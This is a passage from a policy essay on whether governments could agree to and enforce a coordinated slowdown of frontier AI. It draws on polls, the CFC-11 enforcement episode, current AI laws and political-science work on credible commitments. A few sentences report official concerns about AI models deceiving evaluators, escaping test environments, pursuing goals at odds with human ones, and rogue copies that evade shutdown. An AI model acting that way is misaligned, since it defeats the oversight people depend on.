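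Even when a company warns of danger, people have reason to question its motives. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence. A government would struggle to check such a warning by testing the models itself. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) explains that most regulators lack the computing power and staff, and rely on what developers choose to tell them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help, because someone other than the company could confirm or deny a warning.

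The warning reached the American president. Donald Trump called such warnings a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it. Even so, he met the heads of several AI companies at the White House in late September, and they signed a voluntary accord. According to Amodei, it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord came about two months after employees published their letter, which is quick by the standards of international policy, but it does not slow anyone down.

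### Public opinion on slowing AI

Most Americans agree with the employees. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and around half of Republicans thought it was too fast. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, and twice as many saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH).

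Answers change when a question mentions China. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that when CBS and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in September 2026, most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents still wanted the country to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop. Americans can slow down without giving up their lead if China does too, so these answers fit a coordinated delay better than a halt by one country. None of these pollsters asked about an agreement in those terms.

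It is less clear that such opinions will decide an election. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so they could not easily express their worry by switching parties. Americans also have little trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% do, the lowest figure in any country covered by Stanford HAI (2026), compared with a global average of 54%. On this measure, the American government lacks some of the legitimacy it would need, even though the public wants the policy.

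For Europe, the best evidence is a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. The countries included France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom (GZERO Media, 2026). Public First found majority support for a pause on AI development in nearly every country, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. But only a little over a third of respondents counted AI among their main worries for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Support for a pause is therefore more widespread than strong concern about AI, so a government that ignored that support might face few political consequences.

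Public First did not survey China, and the closest Chinese figures date from the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In a survey by the Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, 27.4% of respondents supported pausing the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. In a separate American survey in 2023, 51% supported a pause. More recent polls suggest the same gap, with more than 85% of Chinese respondents seeing AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans.

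In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Qian warns against taking those answers at face value. State firms had laid off more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999, and Qian thinks people learned from such upheavals that only one response to disruption was allowed. If Qian is right, the polls are an example of Wintrobe's problem, because the Chinese government could not easily tell contentment from resignation either. It also has less reason to worry about the difference than a government facing an election.

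### China's official warnings

Chinese authorities have nonetheless named some of the same dangers as Amodei. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is guidance without legal force, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

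So the government in a closed political system can recognise the danger. This is less surprising than Wintrobe's argument suggests, because much of the bad news came from abroad. American companies and outside investigators had published accounts of incidents at those companies, and Chinese officials could repeat them without embarrassing anyone in Beijing. A harder test would be a serious failure at a leading Chinese company in a project the leadership had praised. Chinese officials might then have the same reasons to keep quiet as those who inflated the grain figures.

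The Chinese authorities have not concluded that development should slow down, and the *Qiushi* article does not call for it. Policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. A state with that much control may be overconfident, since it could not shut down a copy of the AI running abroad.

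China's leaders also worry about different things. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put the security of the regime first in a list of six AI risks, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report. Amodei's essay gave them another reason for suspicion, because it called for both slower progress and tighter limits on chip sales to China. When a reporter asked about it on 14 September, China's foreign ministry complained of threat narratives and vicious competition. Zhao reads this as a reply to how Amodei framed the issue. If so, it is still unclear how Beijing would respond to a proposal that did not also protect an American lead.

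### Waiting for a crisis

A disaster might persuade the US and Chinese governments to act if voters and internal warnings have not moved them far enough. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House in March 2026, argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They say that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. A crisis could shorten the time for decisions and weaken those who would normally block them.

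Wilkinson and colleagues' examples include Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear accident of April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later governments agreed a convention that required states to give early warning of such accidents. That speed supports Wilkinson and colleagues' argument, but the convention did not require any state to build fewer reactors.

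They accept that a crisis is not enough by itself, because the response also depends on how people understand the event, whether they accept someone's authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main players' interests align. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries were already in place, and every major economy was suffering. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day through a flaw that Microsoft had already issued a fix for. Britain reformed its cyber defences, but little changed internationally because no international body had the job of responding. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and governments still mostly acted separately.

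Governance quality matters even if the crisis argument is right, because a state with trusted experts and working institutions can make more use of the opening a crisis creates. Democracies will not always be better prepared. Wilkinson and colleagues note that trust in government, the media and science has fallen sharply across democracies over two decades, and they expect responses to stall where people dispute who has the authority to act.

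Events since March have weakened the argument a little. Although the 2026 incidents did limited damage, the United States and China agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI, and American officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of certain incidents. In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had agreed on "joint guardrails". The incidents may not have been the cause, since the two sides were already preparing a state visit and had other reasons to talk. Still, it did not take a catastrophe for them to agree to a dialogue. They have not agreed to limit development, which is harder, and Wilkinson and colleagues could still be right about that.

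The test ban also suggests that an alarming event can take years to have an effect. The moratorium began more than four years after the Bikini test. The treaty came nine years after the test, and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments might not have nine years after the first serious AI disaster. The public might also blame hackers or a foreign power rather than the technology, and demand faster development for defence, much as most Americans wanted to resume nuclear testing in 1961.

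## Making a state's own developers comply

Companies train most AI models, so a government could join a coordinated delay in good faith and still break it by failing to stop a company on its own territory. In the worked example of the trust threshold, lowering the rival's chance of controlling its developers from 80% to 60% was enough to ruin the deal.

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments' lack of money, staff or expertise, and to conditions that change faster than governments can adapt. A pollution treaty, for example, binds the state, but private firms do most of the polluting, so the state has to write rules, train inspectors and catch offenders. Punishing a government for failing at this doesn't fix a shortage of inspectors,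 so Chayes and Chayes recommended shared data, clearer rules, technical help and pressure to explain lapses. Scholars call this the managerial account.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that states keep most treaties without much threat of punishment, but suspected that most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to cancel that gain. On this enforcement account, states that break demanding agreements do so by choice.

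A coordinated delay would be a very deep agreement, since it would require states to give up military and economic advantages they badly want. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, technical help would not be enough to sustain it. Some breaches might still come from a government's weak control over its developers, but a rival would struggle to tell these from deliberate breaches, because a government that cannot find a hidden data centre and one that chooses not to look will both report that they found nothing.

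### The return of a banned chemical

The best-documented case of a state failing to control its own firms under a successful treaty concerns CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required developing countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. China joined in 1991, received money from a fund financed by industrialised countries, and reported that it had met the deadline.

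In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. It estimated that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006 (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Somebody was probably making the gas in secret, most likely in East Asia.

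The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the source by posing as a customer and contacting 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers online. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) called the practice common across the industry, based on detailed conversations with company executives.

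Firms that advertise online may not be typical, but air measurements pointed to the same place. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) combined wind models with readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up pollution from the Chinese mainland. It found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, roughly half of the global rise, and that most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has found the source of the rest of the global rise, partly because few stations cover other parts of Asia, Africa and South America.

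NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the yearly emissions before, during and after the episode, in tonnes:

| | 2008–12 | 2014–17 (world: to 2018) | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 52,000 ± 10,000 |
| **Eastern China** | 7,200 ± 1,500 | 15,000 ± 4,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11, so emissions did not fall to zero. Secret production must have been much larger than the extra emissions, because new foam traps much of the gas. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that unreported production worldwide averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018.

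### How local enforcement failed

China closely supervised the firms it expected to cause trouble. It had consolidated the production of ozone-depleting chemicals in about 50 companies, which had quotas and frequent inspections. But the illegal use was in the foam industry, which has many small and medium-sized firms. They bought CFC-11 already blended into one of the liquids used to make foam, so an inspector who did not test the liquid would miss it. Yang adds that regulators had no procedures, equipment or suitable penalties for a chemical they thought had been phased out.

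The firms also had a new reason to cheat. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began phasing out the legal substitute for the banned CFC-11 in 2013. EIA hypothesizes that these changes made the substitute more expensive and led foam makers to return to CFC-11. So far, this fits the managerial account well, because conditions changed while the state's capacity stayed the same.

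Other evidence, reported by Caixin, suggests that some local officials lacked the will to enforce the ban. Staff at a factory in Hebei told EIA that they received tips before central government inspections, and that workers then hid the materials. In 2015 inspectors in Shandong found that a single company had made 1,102 tons of CFC-11 in less than a year. Two years later the head of compliance at the province's environmental office wrote in a trade journal that many firms there bought or used it illegally, because it was cheap and they ran little risk of punishment. The national campaign began only after foreigners had noticed the problem, although this provincial official had written about it a year before the *Nature* paper.

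The penalties were too small to be much of a deterrent. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* describes the first Chinese prosecution for using the gas, against a company called Minghe that had used 850 tonnes over three years. Minghe paid a fine of 700,000 yuan and gave up 1.4 million yuan in profits, and one employee went to prison for ten months. Being caught therefore cost the company 2.1 million yuan. If the 1.4 million was all it had gained, a company in its position could expect to profit from cheating unless it thought its chance of being caught was above two-thirds.

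Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning therefore fits the firms, which cheated because it was profitable. Chayes and Chayes's reasoning better fits the national government, which gained little from the illegal foam and had reason to protect its good record under the treaty.

### How the central government corrected it

EIA began giving company names to the Chinese authorities in June 2018. In July the environment ministry demolished two secret factories, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop. According to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which is the Chinese government's own account, officials inspected 1,172 companies from August to October, eventually fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, and inspected another 656 companies the following summer.

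The ministry also began to monitor the raw material for CFC-11, carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 Chinese plants generated as a by-product. From June 2019 it kept supervisors at all 16 every day, in two-week shifts. Some producers of a related gas set up a hotline that offered informants rewards of up to 500,000 yuan. China also planned its own network to monitor these gases in the air, with measurements due to begin in 2022. Yang notes that China substantially raised its penalties in 2024.

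While taking these steps, the government disputed the accusation. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, its delegates condemned EIA's report as baseless. In November 2018 China admitted to the other parties that its monitoring system was "extremely weak", but in May 2019 a ministry spokesman still maintained that investigators had found no large-scale illegal use in foam. A rival that judged China by its public denials would have underestimated how much it was doing.

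By 2019, emissions from eastern China were back at or below their pre-2013 level. China's government, which faced no competitive elections, had taken less than two years to correct a failure that had gone on for about five.

It is less certain how much the crackdown contributed to this. The two factories with stocks of CFC-11 held 43 tonnes between them, while total production must have been thousands of tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues say that tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the global fall, but they note how little production the inspections found. Many producers may have stopped before an inspector reached them. Measurements of related gases suggest that secret production in eastern China was already declining during 2017 and 2018, so part of the fall may have come before the *Nature* paper.

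The later record is mixed too. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting success with a related banned gas, based on measurements taken after 2020. The evidence is worse for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste and that governments agreed in 2016 to have destroyed. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (*Communications Earth and Environment*, 2024) found global emissions of 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China were also substantially higher than reported. Fixing the CFC-11 breach evidently did not give China a system able to catch the next breach.

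Democracies also struggled to enforce the Montreal Protocol. When the United States ended most of its CFC production in the mid-1990s, smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes a year, and officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among illegal imports by value. This happened even though American inspectors had enough money and legal powers, because CFCs were worth a great deal to people with older cars and air conditioners.

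Frontier AI now looks more like the 50 supervised chemical producers than the foam industry. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and those runs need equipment that a government can trace. But if the trend that Scher and colleagues cite continues, a given capability will need less computing each year. In a long delay, a government would therefore have to supervise many more organisations, including some it didn't know existed.

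Catching a violation late would also be more dangerous with AI than with CFC-11. According to NOAA, by 2019 eastern China had about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 locked in foam and other products than it had before 2013. This will leak out for years whatever inspectors do, but the damage to the ozone layer should be small. A government that closed an AI company after it had trained a forbidden model would still have to find every copy, and a single one might be enough to cause a disaster. It would also have had no warning like the one from the Korean and Japanese stations, because training a model does not release a distinctive gas that a neighbour can measure.

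### When scientists restrained themselves

In one case researchers stopped before any government told them to. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The signers worried that such experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer genes. Laboratories around the world complied, and no breach is known. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

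The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, in a field where most researchers relied on public grants and knew one another. The rules that followed soon came under commercial pressure. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, were competing to clone the insulin gene, which companies also hoped to do first, and they used a piece of DNA that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified for such work. AI researchers are in a much bigger race, and their employers could replace anyone who declined to take part. Berg's example therefore suggests that researchers can start a pause quickly, but not that they could keep one going for years against their employers' wishes.

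### What governments can enforce on AI companies now

No major government has a law that caps the training of AI models. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, to internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so the government could not take a company to court for ignoring it.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, keep to it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also give the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which few laws elsewhere cover. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But a company can largely choose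 its own plan, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Illinois bars AI from providing therapy and forbids employers to use it in ways that discriminate, but neither law would slow the training of a more capable model.

California's law is weaker than the bill its legislature passed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Several large AI companies and investors lobbied against that bill, and the governor vetoed it. Federal politicians have tried to remove such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a multi-year plan to discourage states from regulating AI, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

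The industry has also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to help candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. This split makes regulatory capture harder, because legislators can get money and technical advice from a company that disagrees with its competitors, but private firms still pay for much of the debate about how to regulate them.

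The European Union has the strongest formal powers over the most capable models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate such models itself, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is enough to affect its decisions.

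The Union has yet to show that it will use these powers, and it has already put off some related duties. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. Under pressure from businesses, and with technical standards running late, lawmakers moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules have little to do with frontier training, but their postponement suggests how a European government might treat a costly delay once its own firms complained.

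China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers an AI service to the public. Some providers must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities before launch. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed by The Indian Express. The rules do not cover research that never becomes a public service. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, may not clearly count as providing a service either. China's national framework on frontier risks recommends that developers check safety during training but does not require it. Outside evaluators have no continuing right of access to the laboratories.

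A coordinated delay would have to restrict training. The Chinese and European rules apply largely when a product comes to market, so a company could comply with them while training a far more capable model for its own use. California's law covers such a model but only requires the company to report on it. All three governments would need new powers, though the Chinese leadership could probably create them fastest.

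China's regulators depend on the leaders of the Communist Party. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads on AI services, is also a Party office. That gives it enough authority to discipline very large companies, but it would have no standing to object if Party leaders decided to let a promising laboratory carry on. Enforcement also tends to come in intense campaigns, and it is uneven between them.

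Local governments are another weak point. Provinces and cities compete for AI companies and data centres, and their officials benefit from growth. Local officials have protected polluters for similar reasons. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality sensors to lower the readings. The central government found out, and courts later jailed several of them.

Germany has had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which for years sold cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. American researchers and regulators caught this in 2014 and 2015, after the German regulator had missed it. Free elections had not made the German government look hard at one of the country's largest employers, in which the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the voting rights. It mattered more that someone outside Germany could test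 the cars and had nothing to lose by publishing the results.

### Halting a firm and keeping it halted

An autocracy might still be better at enforcing a delay, because it can stop a company by order, while a democracy has to deal with courts, property rights and lobbyists. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the sale of shares in Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, which would have been a record at the time. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. No court had to approve the decision, and Ma did not challenge it publicly.

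The American government did something similar in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models that Friday night, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026). It cut off every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Neither lobbying nor a lawsuit delayed the shutdown.

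Anthropic's obedience is weak evidence that the government could enforce a delay. The order, as Anthropic described it, restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid the company to train others. The government didn't publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relied on Anthropic's account, which mentioned unspecified national security authorities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Those controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are an odd basis for stopping Americans from developing it at home.

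The order also covered only one company. Muhammad Amir recalls in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that Anthropic noted rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. The case supports the conclusion that halting one developer achieves little if its competitors can carry on. Amir goes further than the case supports, concluding that governments have lost the political capacity to stop AI because capability moves elsewhere when one of them tries.

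Courts might have mattered more if Anthropic had fought the order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who imposed a delay on AI companies without a clear law behind it could lose in the same way. If Congress had passed such a law, the companies would have a much weaker case, and a later president could not repeal it without Congress.

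An autocracy can issue the order without that preparation, but it may find it harder to know whether people are still obeying. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which uses specialised chips in large, power-hungry sites somewhat like data centres. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of world mining at 44% that May, zero in July and about 22% by September. Miners can disguise their location, so some had probably kept mining in secret over the summer. Mining is easier to scatter than a frontier training run, which for now needs thousands of chips working closely together. But a large part of the industry survived even though the Chinese government wanted the ban, publicised it widely and controlled the electricity supply.

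American power plants kept to a limit on sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, for much longer. A 1990 law required each plant to hold a permit for every ton it emitted. A plant that exceeded its permits owed $2,000 for each excess ton, while a permit usually cost less than $200 in the programme's early years. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously and the fine was automatic, so a plant could not hope that an inspector would miss a breach or that a friendly official would reduce the penalty. Nearly every plant complied, under presidents of both parties, and the plants' emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to under 8 million in 2008.

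AI regulators have no instrument as simple as a sulphur monitor. Complying would also be harder for AI companies, because the power companies could meet the limit by burning cleaner coal, while an AI company under a delay would have to give up the models it most wants to build. Even so, the power companies and coal states blocked acid-rain bills in Congress for most of the 1980s. If a democracy took as long to pass a law on AI, companies could already have built the models the law was meant to prevent.

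## Making a promise that a rival can believe

A government that can control its developers still has to persuade its rival that it will remain willing to do so. Its leaders cannot do this with words alone, since leaders who planned to cheat would say the same things. Political scientists have described three ways domestic institutions can make a promise more believable: audience costs, veto players and ratification.

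Fearon (1994) set out the theory of audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model of a crisis, each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Domestic audiences punish a leader who backs down, and the punishment grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who don't want to fight therefore have reason to back down early, so each side learns how willing the other is to fight by watching how far it escalates.

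A promise to delay AI would gain credibility in a similar way if voters punished leaders who broke it. The rival has to see that the leader would lose more than they gained by cheating. In the version of the worked example where a government valued the shared world at only 0.55, cheating on a compliant rival gained it 0.005, so even a small political penalty would be enough. But voters can only punish a breach they know about, and a forbidden training run, unlike an empty threat, might stay secret for months.

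Veto players make a promise harder to reverse. Suppose a president alone can end an agreement, and there is a 50% chance that the next president will want to. If two legislative chambers also had to agree, each with an independent 50% chance of doing so, the risk would fall to 12.5%. Veto players can also block a government from joining an agreement, so a government with many of them will make fewer promises. George Tsebelis, who developed the theory in *Veto Players* (2002), pointed out that bodies with the same preferences count as one, so a president whose party controls both chambers may face no real veto.

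Ratification shows a rival how much support a promise has at home. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and each also has to win approval at home. He called the set of agreements that would win approval a country's win-set. Suppose American legislators would approve a delay of one to three years, and China's leadership would accept two to five. The two countries could agree on two to three years. If the Senate's two-thirds rule lowered the American maximum to eighteen months, no deal would be possible. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing more. But it also increases the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a leader sincerely makes a deal and then fails to get it approved.

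Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that promises are more credible when legislatures take part in making them. Legislators who will have to pass the necessary laws reveal in advance what they will support, so the other country doesn't have to rely only on the leader's word. Some of her evidence came from the European Union, where countries whose parliaments scrutinized ministers closely, such as Denmark, tended to implement European laws better.

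### Whether voters punish broken promises

Audience costs are hard to observe in history, because leaders who expect punishment for backing down avoid making threats they might not carry out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments instead. In one, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and half that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. When the president stayed out, 33% disapproved, compared with 49% after the empty threat, a difference of 16 points (95% interval: 10 to 22).

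Politicians seem to expect this reaction. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave British members of parliament almost the same story (*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, 2009). Of the 27 MPs who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. But when Tomz asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down, only 46% chose the democrat, while 32% chose the dictator and the rest saw no difference. Some MPs reasoned that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with, depends on looking strong, and may be killed after losing power.

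Tomz studied threats to act, but a coordinated delay is a promise to hold back. In a related survey experiment, Americans also withdrew support from a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then used force. That is encouraging, but *Arms versus Democratic Allies* (DiGiuseppe and Poast 2016) cites research finding that leaders can often escape punishment by saying that new information changed their minds. A president who wanted to end an AI delay would usually have such an excuse. Intelligence might suggest that the rival was cheating, or a company might announce a new safety method, and voters could not check either claim.

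### Autocrats have audiences too

In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks challenged the assumption that audience costs depend on elections. She argued that leaders face these costs when people at home are able and willing to remove them, when those people think worse of a leader who makes an empty threat than of one who makes none, and when foreigners can see that removal is possible. Generals or party officials can meet these conditions as well as voters can. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Khrushchev after securing the cooperation of the KGB, the secret police, which he did not fully control. Nearly all of these officials kept their posts, and Western newspapers had been reporting on Khrushchev's insecurity since at least 1961.

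Weeks tested the argument on disputes between states from 1946 to 1999. She treated a threat as more credible if the target did not respond with military action of its own. After adjusting for factors such as military strength and distance, she estimated how likely a target was to respond in that way:

| Government making the threat | Chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party state or monarchy run by a ruling family | about 27% |
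| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

In a personalist regime, one ruler controls the security services and senior appointments, so insiders cannot safely organise against him. Of the governments in the table, only personalist regimes differed from stable democracies by more than chance could easily explain. But the data are rough. Snyder and Borghard note in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that the databases behind the best-known studies include many disputes in which no leader made a relevant threat, and Weeks used similar records.

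If Weeks is right, the credibility of a Chinese promise depends on how far Xi Jinping shares power. The Communist Party has its own organisation and routes to high office, which suggests rule by a party rather than by one man. But in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and in October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior military officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Weeks lists purges among the signs that a leader rules alone. If Xi rules alone, other countries could rely on his promise only as long as he wanted to keep it.

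### Doubts from the historical record

Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for signs of audience costs and found hardly any, though they chose cases that should have suited the theory. The clearest ultimatum was in the Suez crisis of 1956, but they class it as a case where a democratic leader backed down and the public did not punish him. Leaders usually kept their threats vague so that they could retreat. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

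The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), which examines great-power crises that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders don't try to create audience costs, that their opponents ignore such costs, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, replies that leaders would not work so hard to avoid making clear commitments if they could break them without penalty.

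Slantchev also gives a case in which an opponent did notice. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, negotiated privately with China over their border until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. After a public outcry, he refused to make concessions. According to Slantchev, China concluded that Nehru was committed to this position and went to war in 1962. Snyder and Borghard count the same war as evidence against the theory because China did not back down. Both could be right, since the public commitment may have been believable without helping India.

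These criticisms matter less for a popular delay than for an unpopular one. If voters judge policies on their merits, they will defend a delay they support whether or not the leader promised it, but a promise will do little to protect a delay they oppose. Elections may matter less than the press. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates each country's audience costs without assuming that democracies have higher ones, and finds that a free press and rules for removing the executive matter in addition to regime type. Journalists would be especially useful during a delay because they might uncover a secret breach.

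### When the people who promised leave office

Audience costs fall on the leader who made the promise. A successor who campaigned against it loses little by breaking it and might lose more by keeping it.

*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) gives two related explanations for why democracies could be worse partners. Most voters won't make the effort to follow foreign policy, which gives organised interest groups an advantage. New governments also bring in people who benefit from different policies. The paper measures reliability by whether states intervened to help their allies, rather than by how long alliances lasted, and finds that democracies were less reliable. Both explanations are relevant to AI, since the companies that would lose most from a delay are organised and already spend heavily on elections.

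Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues defended democracies partly by reading the treaties more closely. Many alliances do not require members to fight. Some require only consultation or neutrality, and others apply only to particular enemies. Alan Sabrosky had earlier estimated that states honoured about 27% of their alliances when war came. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) compared what states did with what they had promised, and put the figure at about 75%. Leeds later found that democracies were less likely than other states to break alliance commitments in wartime. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) found that a change in the groups supporting a leader made violations more likely in autocracies but not in democracies.

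According to DiGiuseppe and Poast, Mattes argues that a defence pact that a legislature has ratified becomes part of the country's law, so a new government cannot easily discard it. An agreement merely to consult offers less protection, so Mattes expects democracies to be more reliable only in defence pacts. Gartzke and Gleditsch partly agree, since they think democracies gain more from formal commitments than other states do.

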